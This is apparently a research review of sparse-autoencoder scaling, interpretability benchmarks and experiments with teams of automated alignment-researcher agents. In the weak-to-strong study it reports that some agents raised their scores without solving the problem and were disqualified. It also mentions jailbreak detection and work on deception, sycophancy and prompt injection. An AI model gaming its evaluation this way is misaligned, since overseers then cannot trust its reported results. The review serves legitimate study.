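Their work on dead latents, which stop activating during training, may have saved even more compute. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents died in their tests. They changed the starting weights and added a second loss that trains dead latents, and only 7 per cent died in their largest SAE. The added loss raised training compute by about 10 per cent. Compared with the worst case of 90 per cent dying, the fix gives about nine times as many working latents. Getting that many by enlarging the dictionary,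 with 90 per cent still dying, would take roughly 40 times the compute if training tokens also grew according to the n^0.65 rule.

SAE training can require several terabytes of stored activations. Koriagin and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 across their main experiments by training SAEs repeatedly on a smaller set. With 16,000 latents and 1.28 billion training tokens, counting repeats, an SAE needed only 20 million distinct activations to come within half a percentage point of the best result for the share of variation explained. Reusing activations does not reduce the compute for training the SAE itself, but the subject model has to produce far fewer of them.

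The curve lets researchers measure the value of such ideas in compute, much as chess researchers converted playing strength into efficiency. At 32 active latents, a method that removes 11 per cent of the removable error at every size reduces error as much as doubling the dictionary, which takes about three times the compute. If researchers tracked these gains each year, they could compare an agenda's progress with its headcount. They would also need to count the time spent on designs that failed, which published papers rarely record. We can't tell from the nine names on the OpenAI paper how many months of work the improvements took.

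We also can't credit the improvements to people alone. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with one million, four million and 34 million latents, and found that about 2, 35 and 65 per cent of the latents were dead, respectively. A team that could train only the smallest SAE would hardly have noticed the problem. Large training runs can therefore help researchers find out which ideas they need, even when the runs reduce the error only slightly.

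If the curvature of the activations leaves an error that no dictionary of fixed directions can remove, more compute would barely improve reconstructions near that floor, and reducing the error further would require a better method. Zaher and colleagues suggest replacing fixed directions with latents that follow the local shape of the activations, but they leave building such a dictionary to future work.

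## Whether lower SAE error means more useful interpretability

The scaling curve shows how reconstruction error falls as compute increases. To justify buying more compute, a funder also needs to know whether lower error helps anyone understand a model.

An SAE's error can fall without making the SAE more useful for interpretability. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with only one latent active at a time. It would be a lookup table with an entry for every possible list of activations, and it wouldn't explain any of them.

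### Four tests of usefulness

Karvonen and colleagues applied SAEBench, a set of eight measures, to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. SAEBench includes three of the four kinds of test that matter most here.

Sparse probing checks whether a single latent matches a concept that people can name. Researchers take texts with known labels, such as the writer's profession, and find the latent whose average activation differs most between two groups. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on that latent alone. If the probe is accurate, the SAE has learned a single latent for the concept, although it was trained without the labels.

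In automated explanation, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of it. A judge model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71 if none of those ten activated it. Scores therefore have less room to vary than a scale from 0 to 1 suggests.

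Another test, which SAEBench calls spurious correlation removal (SCR), measures whether researchers can remove a spurious cue. They train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They switch off the latents most closely tied to gender, then test the classifier on a balanced group. If its accuracy rises from 60 to 75 per cent, and a classifier trained on profession alone would reach 90, the score is 0.5, because accuracy rose by 15 of a possible 30 points.

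Steering means changing a latent while the model generates text, to see whether the text reflects that latent's concept. SAEBench doesn't test open-ended steering, but it includes a narrower test called RAVEL, in which researchers swap some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". With a good SAE, they can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

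### Results as dictionaries grow

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also scored SAEs with up to a million latents from Gemma Scope, the set Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models.

| Measure | Change as dictionaries grow |
|---|---|
| How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | Improves |
| Automated explanation | Improves |
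| Sparse probing | Little difference |
| Removing a spurious cue | Worsens for most designs |
| Absorption (general latents with gaps) | Worsens, but only slightly for one design |

Absorption shows how an SAE can score better on its training objective while becoming harder to interpret. A latent for words starting with S may fire on 95 per cent of them but miss the rest, because more specific latents fire on those words instead. The SAE then needs one fewer active latent for those words, which the training rewards, but a researcher who relied on the general latent would miss some cases without knowing it. A larger dictionary has more latents specific enough to cause this.

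Undertraining might explain some of the decline. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their own SAEs on 500 million tokens, but by the n^0.65 rule, a dictionary 16 times as large needs about six times as many tokens. The same declines appear in Gemma Scope, where the largest dictionaries got more training data, though probably still not enough.

The exception in the table is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one so that some latents stay general. It reconstructs slightly less accurately than the best designs, but its SCR score generally improved with dictionary size. If that result is sound, a new idea changed the return to compute on this measure from negative to positive. A funder who looked only at the older designs would have concluded that larger dictionaries were harmful.

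A more recent experiment suggests that the subject model matters too. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four small models facts about fictional authors. They suppressed the latents most specific to one author, to make the model forget that author but remember the others. They measured selectivity, which is the damage to the model's predictions about the target author divided by the damage to its predictions about the rest.

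| Subject model | Selectivity, 4,000 latents | 16,000 latents | 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 |

Bigger dictionaries clearly helped in the two largest models. Hatua and colleagues think this is because the larger size separates the target author's latents from everyone else's, and in GPT-2 Large the overlap between the two sets did fall by about half. The explanation fits Llama less well, since one measure of overlap rose as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 16,000 latents, even though selectivity improved. Hatua and colleagues also suppressed between 50 and 500 latents whatever the dictionary's size. That is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, so the intervention may have become gentler as well as more precise.

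The gains can also level off. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses SAE features to generate varied training data for language models. Larger dictionaries improved the results slightly at first, but the results plateaued between about 65,000 and 131,000 latents.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE could improve with size and still be worse than a tool that needs less compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison on probing, covering 113 yes/no classification tasks. It compares two hypothetical practitioners, one with five standard methods and one who can also use SAE probes. Each tries the available methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then applies it to new test data.

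With plenty of training data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. SAE probes gave no meaningful benefit when examples were few or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on mislabeled data, they did no better than ordinary logistic regression. Dictionary size made little difference between 16,000 and a million latents. Researchers spent about 14 months mostly on improving reconstruction, and the eight SAE designs released in that time showed a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant.

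A latent that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English did not fire on the French translation. Its score fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 in French, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak comparison can make SAEs look better than they are. SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent of tasks, up from 2.2 per cent, when they could use every word of a text but standard probes could use only the last. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when standard probes could use every word too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

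The main comparison for steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It tested how well the models could be steered to include a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

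Asking the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than a simple method that takes the average activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes. However, that method had labelled examples of each concept, while the SAEs had only a machine-written description of each latent.

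*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gave the SAE labels too. It matched latents to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and used a separate steering strength for each latent. SAEs then came close to the fine-tuning method LoRA, though they still trailed prompting. This is good evidence that poor descriptions had hidden some useful latents. It is weaker evidence about the dictionary as a whole, because the paper kept only the 50 best matches from each set of posts, after filtering for latents likely to steer well.

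Neither steering study shows whether larger dictionaries help. Automated explanation improves with dictionary size, which would matter more if better explanations predicted better steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs to test whether interpretability predicts steering performance, and Jørgensen and Hansen summarise its result as some correlation between the two. However, all 90 SAEs had the same number of latents by default.

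### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task with a direct safety use, detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests were disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the detector's training data. The team also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous prompt contains.

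An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on one SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which also did worse on the new jailbreaks than a probe on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost information that the task needed. Of these results, this one gives the best reason to think that lower error could help, since a better reconstruction might keep more of that information.

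In 2025 the team announced that it would give basic SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. This implies that an additional researcher would achieve more on a different interpretability method. The team based this judgment on several failed applications and known faults such as absorption, not on this experiment alone. It still planned to use SAEs as one tool among others and encouraged work on their limitations instead of on further reducing their reconstruction error.

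These negative results are not fully independent. Two of the DeepMind researchers also co-wrote the probing study, and all three projects relied mainly on Gemma Scope, so a fault in how Google DeepMind trained those SAEs could have affected all three. Kantamneni and colleagues did, however, repeat their core tests on a Llama model.

### SAEs with random parts

If a high score shows that an SAE has learned the model's real concepts, an SAE that could not learn them should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three kinds of restricted SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In the first, every latent's direction stayed fixed at a random starting value, and the rest of the SAE trained normally. In the second, directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting values. In the third, the weights that determine when a latent fires stayed random.

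The second kind came closest to ordinary SAEs. It explained 79 per cent of the variation in activations, compared with 85 per cent for a fully trained SAE. In the study's headline figures, the handicapped and fully trained SAEs scored 0.87 and 0.90 respectively on automated explanation, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL.

The handicap increased the reconstruction error from 0.15 to 0.21, or 40 per cent. In the earlier scaling-law example, a smaller dictionary that took about 3,000 times less compute also had 40 per cent more error. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and random directions may do a different kind of harm than a smaller dictionary does. Still, the 40 per cent increase lowered the probing score by only 0.03 and did not lower the RAVEL score, which suggests that error doesn't matter much for these tests.

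Keeping directions "close to their random start" still left more room for learning than the phrase suggests. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees. A latent that began at right angles to its ideal direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Fixing the directions completely is a stricter test, and in that test training made a clear difference. The SAEs with fixed directions explained only 58 per cent of the variation and scored about 0.6 on RAVEL, though one version matched the trained SAE's 0.70 on sparse probing.

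Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but the TopK design recovered 43 per cent of the features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. Designs with equal error can therefore differ about fivefold in how many features they recover. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgement of SAEs.

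### Discovering concepts nobody has named

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these comparisons test the wrong use. In probing and steering, the researcher already knows the concept and can collect labelled examples, so a method that learns from labels has an obvious advantage. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs should be most valuable when nobody knows what to look for, such as when an auditor wants to find unexpected concepts that bias a model's output. Even *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which concludes that larger SAEs often stop improving or get worse at practical tasks, calls this kind of discovery their clearest advantage.

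SAEs have helped researchers find problems in datasets. The DeepMind team used them to notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in a bracket, which a probe could have exploited. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent, in a dictionary of a million latents, that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences. Its activations conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and a panel of three language models judged about a quarter of a sample of those labels to be wrong. But logistic regression also flagged the mislabelled sentences, and simpler methods could have found the formatting problem too.

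Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of SAEBench, made a different objection in a discussion of the DeepMind results. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat an ordinary probe, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. He thought the experiment tested whether such classifiers do work better, rather than the quality of the SAEs.

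Marks sees most of the value in cases where researchers know about a problem but cannot collect data that isolates it. In the professor and nurse task, a person can read the latents' descriptions and remove the latents about gender without gender labels. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words had also worked well, which made the task less impressive. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, since people could put the effort into creating the missing data instead.

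The 2026 evidence partly supports the defenders. Jørgensen and Hansen found useful latents that earlier labels had missed, and Hatua and colleagues found that larger dictionaries can make forgetting more selective. But both studies start from a known concept, so neither tests discovery. *Less is Enough* comes closer to testing it, since its SAE supplies features that nobody specified in advance, but the benefit of a larger dictionary soon levelled off.

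### How far the tests can be trusted

All these arguments depend on the tests, and Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, has since found serious problems with several of them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) first scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random choices made during scoring. The spread in those scores shows how much two SAEs' scores must differ before scoring each one once can reliably tell them apart.

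| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

TPP, or targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing the latents for one category damages the classifier for that category but not the others. With 50 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. Probing on five datasets is also so noisy that the 0.03 gap between trained and partly random SAEs would mean little if each had been scored only once. Korznikov and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating their runs with three random seeds.

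Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly as they trained. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP both fell during training, as if the SAEs were getting worse. With the usual ten removed, SCR still fell for two of four SAEs. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features of artificial data, and SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

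For the last test, Chanin trained four close variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance. Those seven were all four reconstruction metrics and three of the other 30 (RAVEL and two versions of probing on 113 datasets). On many of the rest, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. This may help explain why researchers have concentrated on reconstruction, where they can most easily see whether a small change has worked.

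The audit weakens much of the evidence that larger dictionaries get worse and some of the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs improve with size, because that evidence comes from SCR and TPP. The absorption results are unaffected, because Chanin did not audit that measure. The finding that dictionary size hardly matters for probing also holds up fairly well, because it comes from the 113 datasets that proved most reliable.

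A flat curve can also come from a test that is too easy. In Chanin's artificial data, probes using 16 latents were over 99 per cent accurate for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Noise can also make a curve look flat. If each doubling of the dictionary added 0.005 to the one-latent probing score on five datasets, a comparison of two single scores would need seven doublings, or 128 times as many latents, to detect the gain.

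Chanin's training experiments did not vary dictionary size, so they do not show whether the metrics can distinguish an SAE with 16,000 latents from one with a million. The metrics may be better at distinguishing those two than at distinguishing close variants, since they agreed with one another more when the SAEs were very different.

### Measuring what compute adds to interpretability

If output is one divided by total error, the error curve implies an elasticity of output with respect to compute of about 0.04. The forgetting experiment provides the closest equivalent for usefulness. Its dictionaries all had the same training settings, so compute was roughly proportional to dictionary size. From 4,000 to 64,000 latents, the elasticity of selectivity with respect to compute was −0.05 for GPT-2 Small, 0.11 for GPT-2 Medium, 0.24 for Llama and 0.59 for GPT-2 Large. Even the sign depends on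 the model, and the largest of the four has only about a billion weights.

SAE research therefore gives a precise estimate of how much additional compute lowers error, but almost no estimate of how much it makes interpretability more useful. A funder cannot use the reduction in error as a measure of the gain in usefulness. Karvonen and colleagues also warn against averaging the usefulness measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs between the measures.

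A better experiment would test discovery directly. One team would train models with hidden behaviours, and investigators who did not know the behaviours would have a fixed number of hours to find them. Three groups of investigators would get SAEs with 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents respectively, all from the same recipe, with several complete training runs at each size. A fourth group would get a partly random SAE, and a fifth would use only simpler tools, such as searching the training data. Comparing the share of hidden behaviours each group found would show what the extra compute had added and whether the learned directions mattered.

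Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent would take about 90 investigations in each group, by the same calculation as for the near-miss study of fellowships, so five groups would need 450. If each investigation took a researcher one day, the experiment would take about two years of one person's working time.

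## Experiments with teams of AI researchers

A trial of SAEs on hidden behaviours would take much less human time if AI agents did the investigating. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments by itself. A laboratory can start five or twenty copies, give every team the same instructions and the same chips, and repeat the trial from the same starting point. Human researchers would remember the first trial when they began the second, and they also differ from one another.

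AARs are also much cheaper than human researchers. Chen and colleagues estimate that running one costs about $4 an hour, while they pay human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, 32 runs with five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $31,000, and the same hours of human work would cost about $1.2 million. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips for the experiments.

Copies of one model probably think more alike than human colleagues do, so adding a fifth copy to a team may help less than adding a fifth person. A trial with AARs measures what a laboratory gains from more agents, but it is only indirect evidence about hiring more people.

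### Nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem

Wen and colleagues gave their AARs the weak-to-strong problem, in which a strong model learns only from a weaker model's labels. The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the AARs' workspaces. The AARs sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the weak-to-strong gap that their method had closed. Wen and colleagues call the task outcome-gradable because a program can score the result.

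As a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training. Each agent had its own workspace but could read the others' findings and copy their code.

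The comparison favours the agents. They could invent methods, while the two people tuned existing ones, and 800 hours is several times what two people usually work in a week. The agents could also check their scores as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods that happened to suit the test data. Some agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the cases they caught.

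Tests on other data better show what the agents achieved. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

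Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post gives its PGR as 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 was apparently never tested in production. The tested method used the strong model's own preferences to correct the weak model's labels, and on production data those preferences were too faint to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly because they tried only one simple way of doing so. One failed attempt doesn't show that the agents' methods cannot transfer, but it is a reason not to treat the rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 as a fourfold gain in scalable oversight.

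### How the agents lost their variety

Wen and colleagues also tested one of the disputed inputs by comparing two teams of nine AARs. In one team, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Agents in the other team chose their own. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished at 0.97. The other reached a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

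Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the ideas are spread across families. It is zero when all nine agents work in the same family and 3.17 bits when each works in a different one. Entropy soon collapsed in the undirected team but not in the directed one. In the best-of-*n* model, the undirected team therefore counts as far fewer than nine independent attempts.

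More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In smaller development runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with these than with vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed, and agents committed to them wasted compute that they would otherwise have redirected. A fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing also made the agents less effective, because it stopped them from using a little compute to check a doubtful assumption before a full training run.

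The main comparison had only one team in each condition, and nine agents who read one another's findings are not independent observations. Some of the gap between 0.97 and 0.7 could therefore be luck.

### Ten failures and thirty human ideas

Chen and colleagues worked on ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method the copies proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip.

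The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated the method's improvement over the untrained model as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. A rise from 60 to 70 per cent, for example, counted as a quarter. They took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero overall if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

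For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. But on three failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

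The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents saw the scores of about 150 methods for each failure, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' top score is also biased upwards because it is the best of many noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of that noise above the true value. People wrote roughly four ideas per failure, and the best of four would be 1.0 standard deviations too high under the same assumption. Real methods differ in quality, so the actual bias is smaller, but it still favours the agents.

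In 30 new runs, the agents were given one human idea per run and had to implement it faithfully before changing or abandoning it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups of runs reached similar scores. This comparison tests whether a person needs to choose the starting point. Chen and colleagues point out that it does not test whether human ideas help at all, because every team began by reading a survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably by people.

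### What the ablations can tell

The sycophancy runs included ablations, which remove part of a system to see how much it mattered. The full set-up closed 23.3 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Without the forum where agents shared their findings, it closed 17.1 per cent. With neither internet access nor a literature review, it closed 20.7 per cent, and with a saved review but no internet access, it closed 29.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the forum and the review appear to matter more than internet access.

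That conclusion is tentative because each condition had only one run, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than these gaps. Cutting off the internet probably did not make the agents better, although 29.4 against 23.3 would imply that if taken literally. The forum result is worth repeating with more runs, because it bears on whether the agents build on each other's work or merely run five searches at once.

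A second set of ablations limited the methods agents could use. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning, with almost any training data, their best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap, even though they proposed more methods than in any other run. The researchers then allowed one more mechanism, which trains the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The best result rose to 18.7 per cent, compared with 26.4 per cent when methods were unrestricted.

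More attempts with a poor set of methods achieved little, and one new mechanism quadrupled the result. This is consistent with a shortage of ideas. But these were single runs on one failure and one small model, so even a 14-point gap could be partly luck.

Chen and colleagues also ran larger teams for longer. Twelve agents, each with eight chips, spent seven days on all ten failures at once. With a 32-billion-weight model, the best score was 17.1 after one day and 21.6 at the end. With a 72-billion-weight model, it was 20.2 after one day and 38.7 by the third. Another 112 submissions over the next 80 hours produced nothing better, so the returns to time clearly fell in the second run. Neither run shows how much twelve agents add over five, because the models, the chips and the scoring had changed too.

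Some of the later gains may also matter less than the scores suggest. The researchers tested methods from different points on the leaderboard in an independent audit. For prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), the middle-ranked method achieved 6.2 points of improvement, compared with 6.6 for the winner. For deception, the middle-ranked method did about as well as the winner. The researchers tested only four methods for each failure, so they could not tell whether the benefit had stopped growing or had only slowed.

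### Why directions helped in one study only

The two studies' findings on seeding seem to conflict. Wen and colleagues found that distinct directions helped a lot, while Chen and colleagues found no benefit from human direction and no correlation between the breadth of ideas and the score.

Chen and colleagues ran their most direct test of seeding on jailbreaks. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one idea shared by all five agents, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The teams with no human idea finished highest, though the difference was within the margin of error. Giving each agent a different idea made the search broader at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, roughly the entropy if ten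 of the last eleven methods came from the same family.

So Chen and colleagues' experiment tested the effect of starting with varied ideas more than the effect of keeping the search varied. In Wen and colleagues' directed team, both the variety and the advantage lasted. Wen and colleagues also seeded their team with vague directions, while Chen and colleagues used complete written methods. Wen and colleagues' development runs also went badly with specific ideas, so the two studies agree more than their main results suggest.

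Convergence may also do less harm when researchers already know a good approach. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods built on published work by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If that approach is close to the best available, trying others would mostly waste effort. Variety might be more valuable on a problem with no established solution, but neither study tested this.

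In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. The agents matched or beat the ordinary runs on the benchmarks. In the audits, the surprising method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Requiring variety can therefore lead agents to a better method, but two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

The studies also differ in their results on production models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is more encouraging than the half-point gain on Sonnet 4, but the test was less independent because the agent was trying to improve the same audit score. The early version had also received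 some alignment training beforehand.

### Experiments that vary the number of agents

Neither Anthropic study varied only the number of agents, so neither measured the returns to more AARs. Wen and colleagues plot PGR against cumulative hours for a team of nine, but the plot doesn't show whether three agents working three times as long would have done as well.

The clearest evidence on team size comes from outside alignment. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran up to 100 agents for 12 hours each on tasks such as speeding up code and formalising a mathematical proof. Agents working separately soon reached diminishing returns, with 50 agents achieving 81 to 100 per cent of the gain from 100. Ten teams of ten, sharing findings only within each team, beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27 per cent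 on average.

A single team of 100 agents did worse than one of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. It also did 8 to 30 per cent worse than the ten small teams. Agents copied one another's best solutions, which helps a small team but makes a large one settle on a solution too early. These results come from one to five runs per team size. The decline may also have come partly from the forum's index, which listed only new and unread posts in the largest teams.

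Going from 10 agents to 20 raised the average score by about 13 per cent when the agents worked in teams of ten, and by about 6 per cent when they worked separately. The corresponding elasticities are 0.17 and 0.09. They measure the effect on the final score rather than on the rate of progress, so they are not estimates of λ.

Wang and colleagues also tested extra time on one task. Doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Adding a second agent for the same six hours raised it by 5.4 points, so parallel work was clearly better on this task. But a 12-hour task is a poor test of Soares's claim that alignment needs decades of study.

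Other researchers found that a team can achieve more than its members would by working separately. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, had AI agents play 25 puzzle games whose rules they had to work out. Three agents who shared their findings solved as many games as 13 separate ones, and five solved as many as 33. Sharing also saved compute, since separate agents needed four to five times as many tokens to match the teams. But all the five-agent teams' complete solutions came from four of the games, and the overall success rate was only 8 per cent. Separate agents did better when each agent could write fewer than about 400,000 tokens, because coordination used too much of the teams' budget.

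Adding agents may not improve results if progress is limited by how many experiments can be run. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents with roughly the same compute for experiments. The teams of 2, 4 and 9 did equally well at improving a small language model's training, and the team of 14 did worse. Two agents did best at predicting how strongly protein variants bind, with a correlation of 0.87 between predictions and measurements, and 14 did worst, with 0.51. Nine agents did best on a drug-safety task. Most of these results come from single runs, but the team of 14 was not the best on any task.

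They then kept the team fixed and varied the number of chips. The average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes with one chip to 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four. These times are close to what we would expect if each experiment needed 2.6 minutes for agents' reasoning and other overheads, plus 7.1 minutes of computing that could be split among the chips. If so, adding chips could never make the work more than about 3.7 times as fast as it was with one chip. Both results point to a low σ on this kind of task, because neither agents nor chips could do much without the other.

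One small experiment has looked at compute in alignment research itself. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), AI agents audited a model by trying to make it misbehave in a particular way. When another agent reviewed each wave of audits and suggested ideas for the next one, the compute needed for an 80 per cent chance of success fell by a factor of 2.2. As with better SAE designs, the value of an idea can be expressed as the compute it saves.

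### Counting inference and experiments separately

Unlike a human researcher's labour, an AAR's labour uses compute, because a model has to run for the agent to think. "Twice the compute" could therefore mean twice as many agent-hours, which is like hiring researchers, or twice as much training for the models under study, which is the kind of compute people usually mean when they say it is scarce. A trial that combined the two could not separate the returns to more researchers from the returns to more compute.

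Most of the experiments do combine them, or change only one.

| Study | Input varied | Inference and experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Starting directions | Neither varied by design |
| Chen and colleagues | Human ideas, information sources and permitted methods | Neither varied by design in these comparisons |
| Gao, Fang and Zitnik | Number of agents; separately, number of chips | Varied separately, but without matching tokens |
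| Park and colleagues | Number of agents, and whether they shared findings | Each extra agent brought its own budget |
| Wang and colleagues | Number of agents, and how to group them | Each extra agent brought its own workspace and hours |

Wen's published cost of $22 per agent-hour covers both inference and training, while Chen's $4 covers only inference, so the difference does not mean that agents became five times cheaper. In one of Chen's 48-hour runs, five agents worked up to 240 agent-hours in total, and training 150 methods for half an hour each used about 75 chip-hours. A trial should report both agent-hours and chip-hours. *AReaL-RSI* (2026), a system for coordinating teams of AI researchers, sets separate limits on inference and experiment costs.

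### A factorial trial

A factorial trial varies several inputs and tests every combination. For an alignment agenda, a team could have 5 or 20 agents, a shared pool of 75 or 300 chip-hours for training, and either no directions or a different vague direction for each agent. The eight resulting kinds of team would all have the same AI model, inference budget per agent, literature and 48-hour limit.

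Each team would submit one final method. Independent evaluators would score it once, on tests that no agent had seen, which avoids the bias from taking the best of 150 noisy scores. The diagnoses then predict different patterns:

| What is scarce | Four times the agents | Four times the training compute | Distinct directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A large gain with either pool of compute | Little change | Little change |
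| Compute | Little change with the small pool, perhaps some gain with the large one | A large gain, even with five agents | Little change |
| Ideas | More versions of the same methods | More tests of the same methods | A large gain, and extra agents and compute become more useful |
| Serial time | Little change by the deadline | Little change, unless experiments finish sooner | Little change by the deadline |

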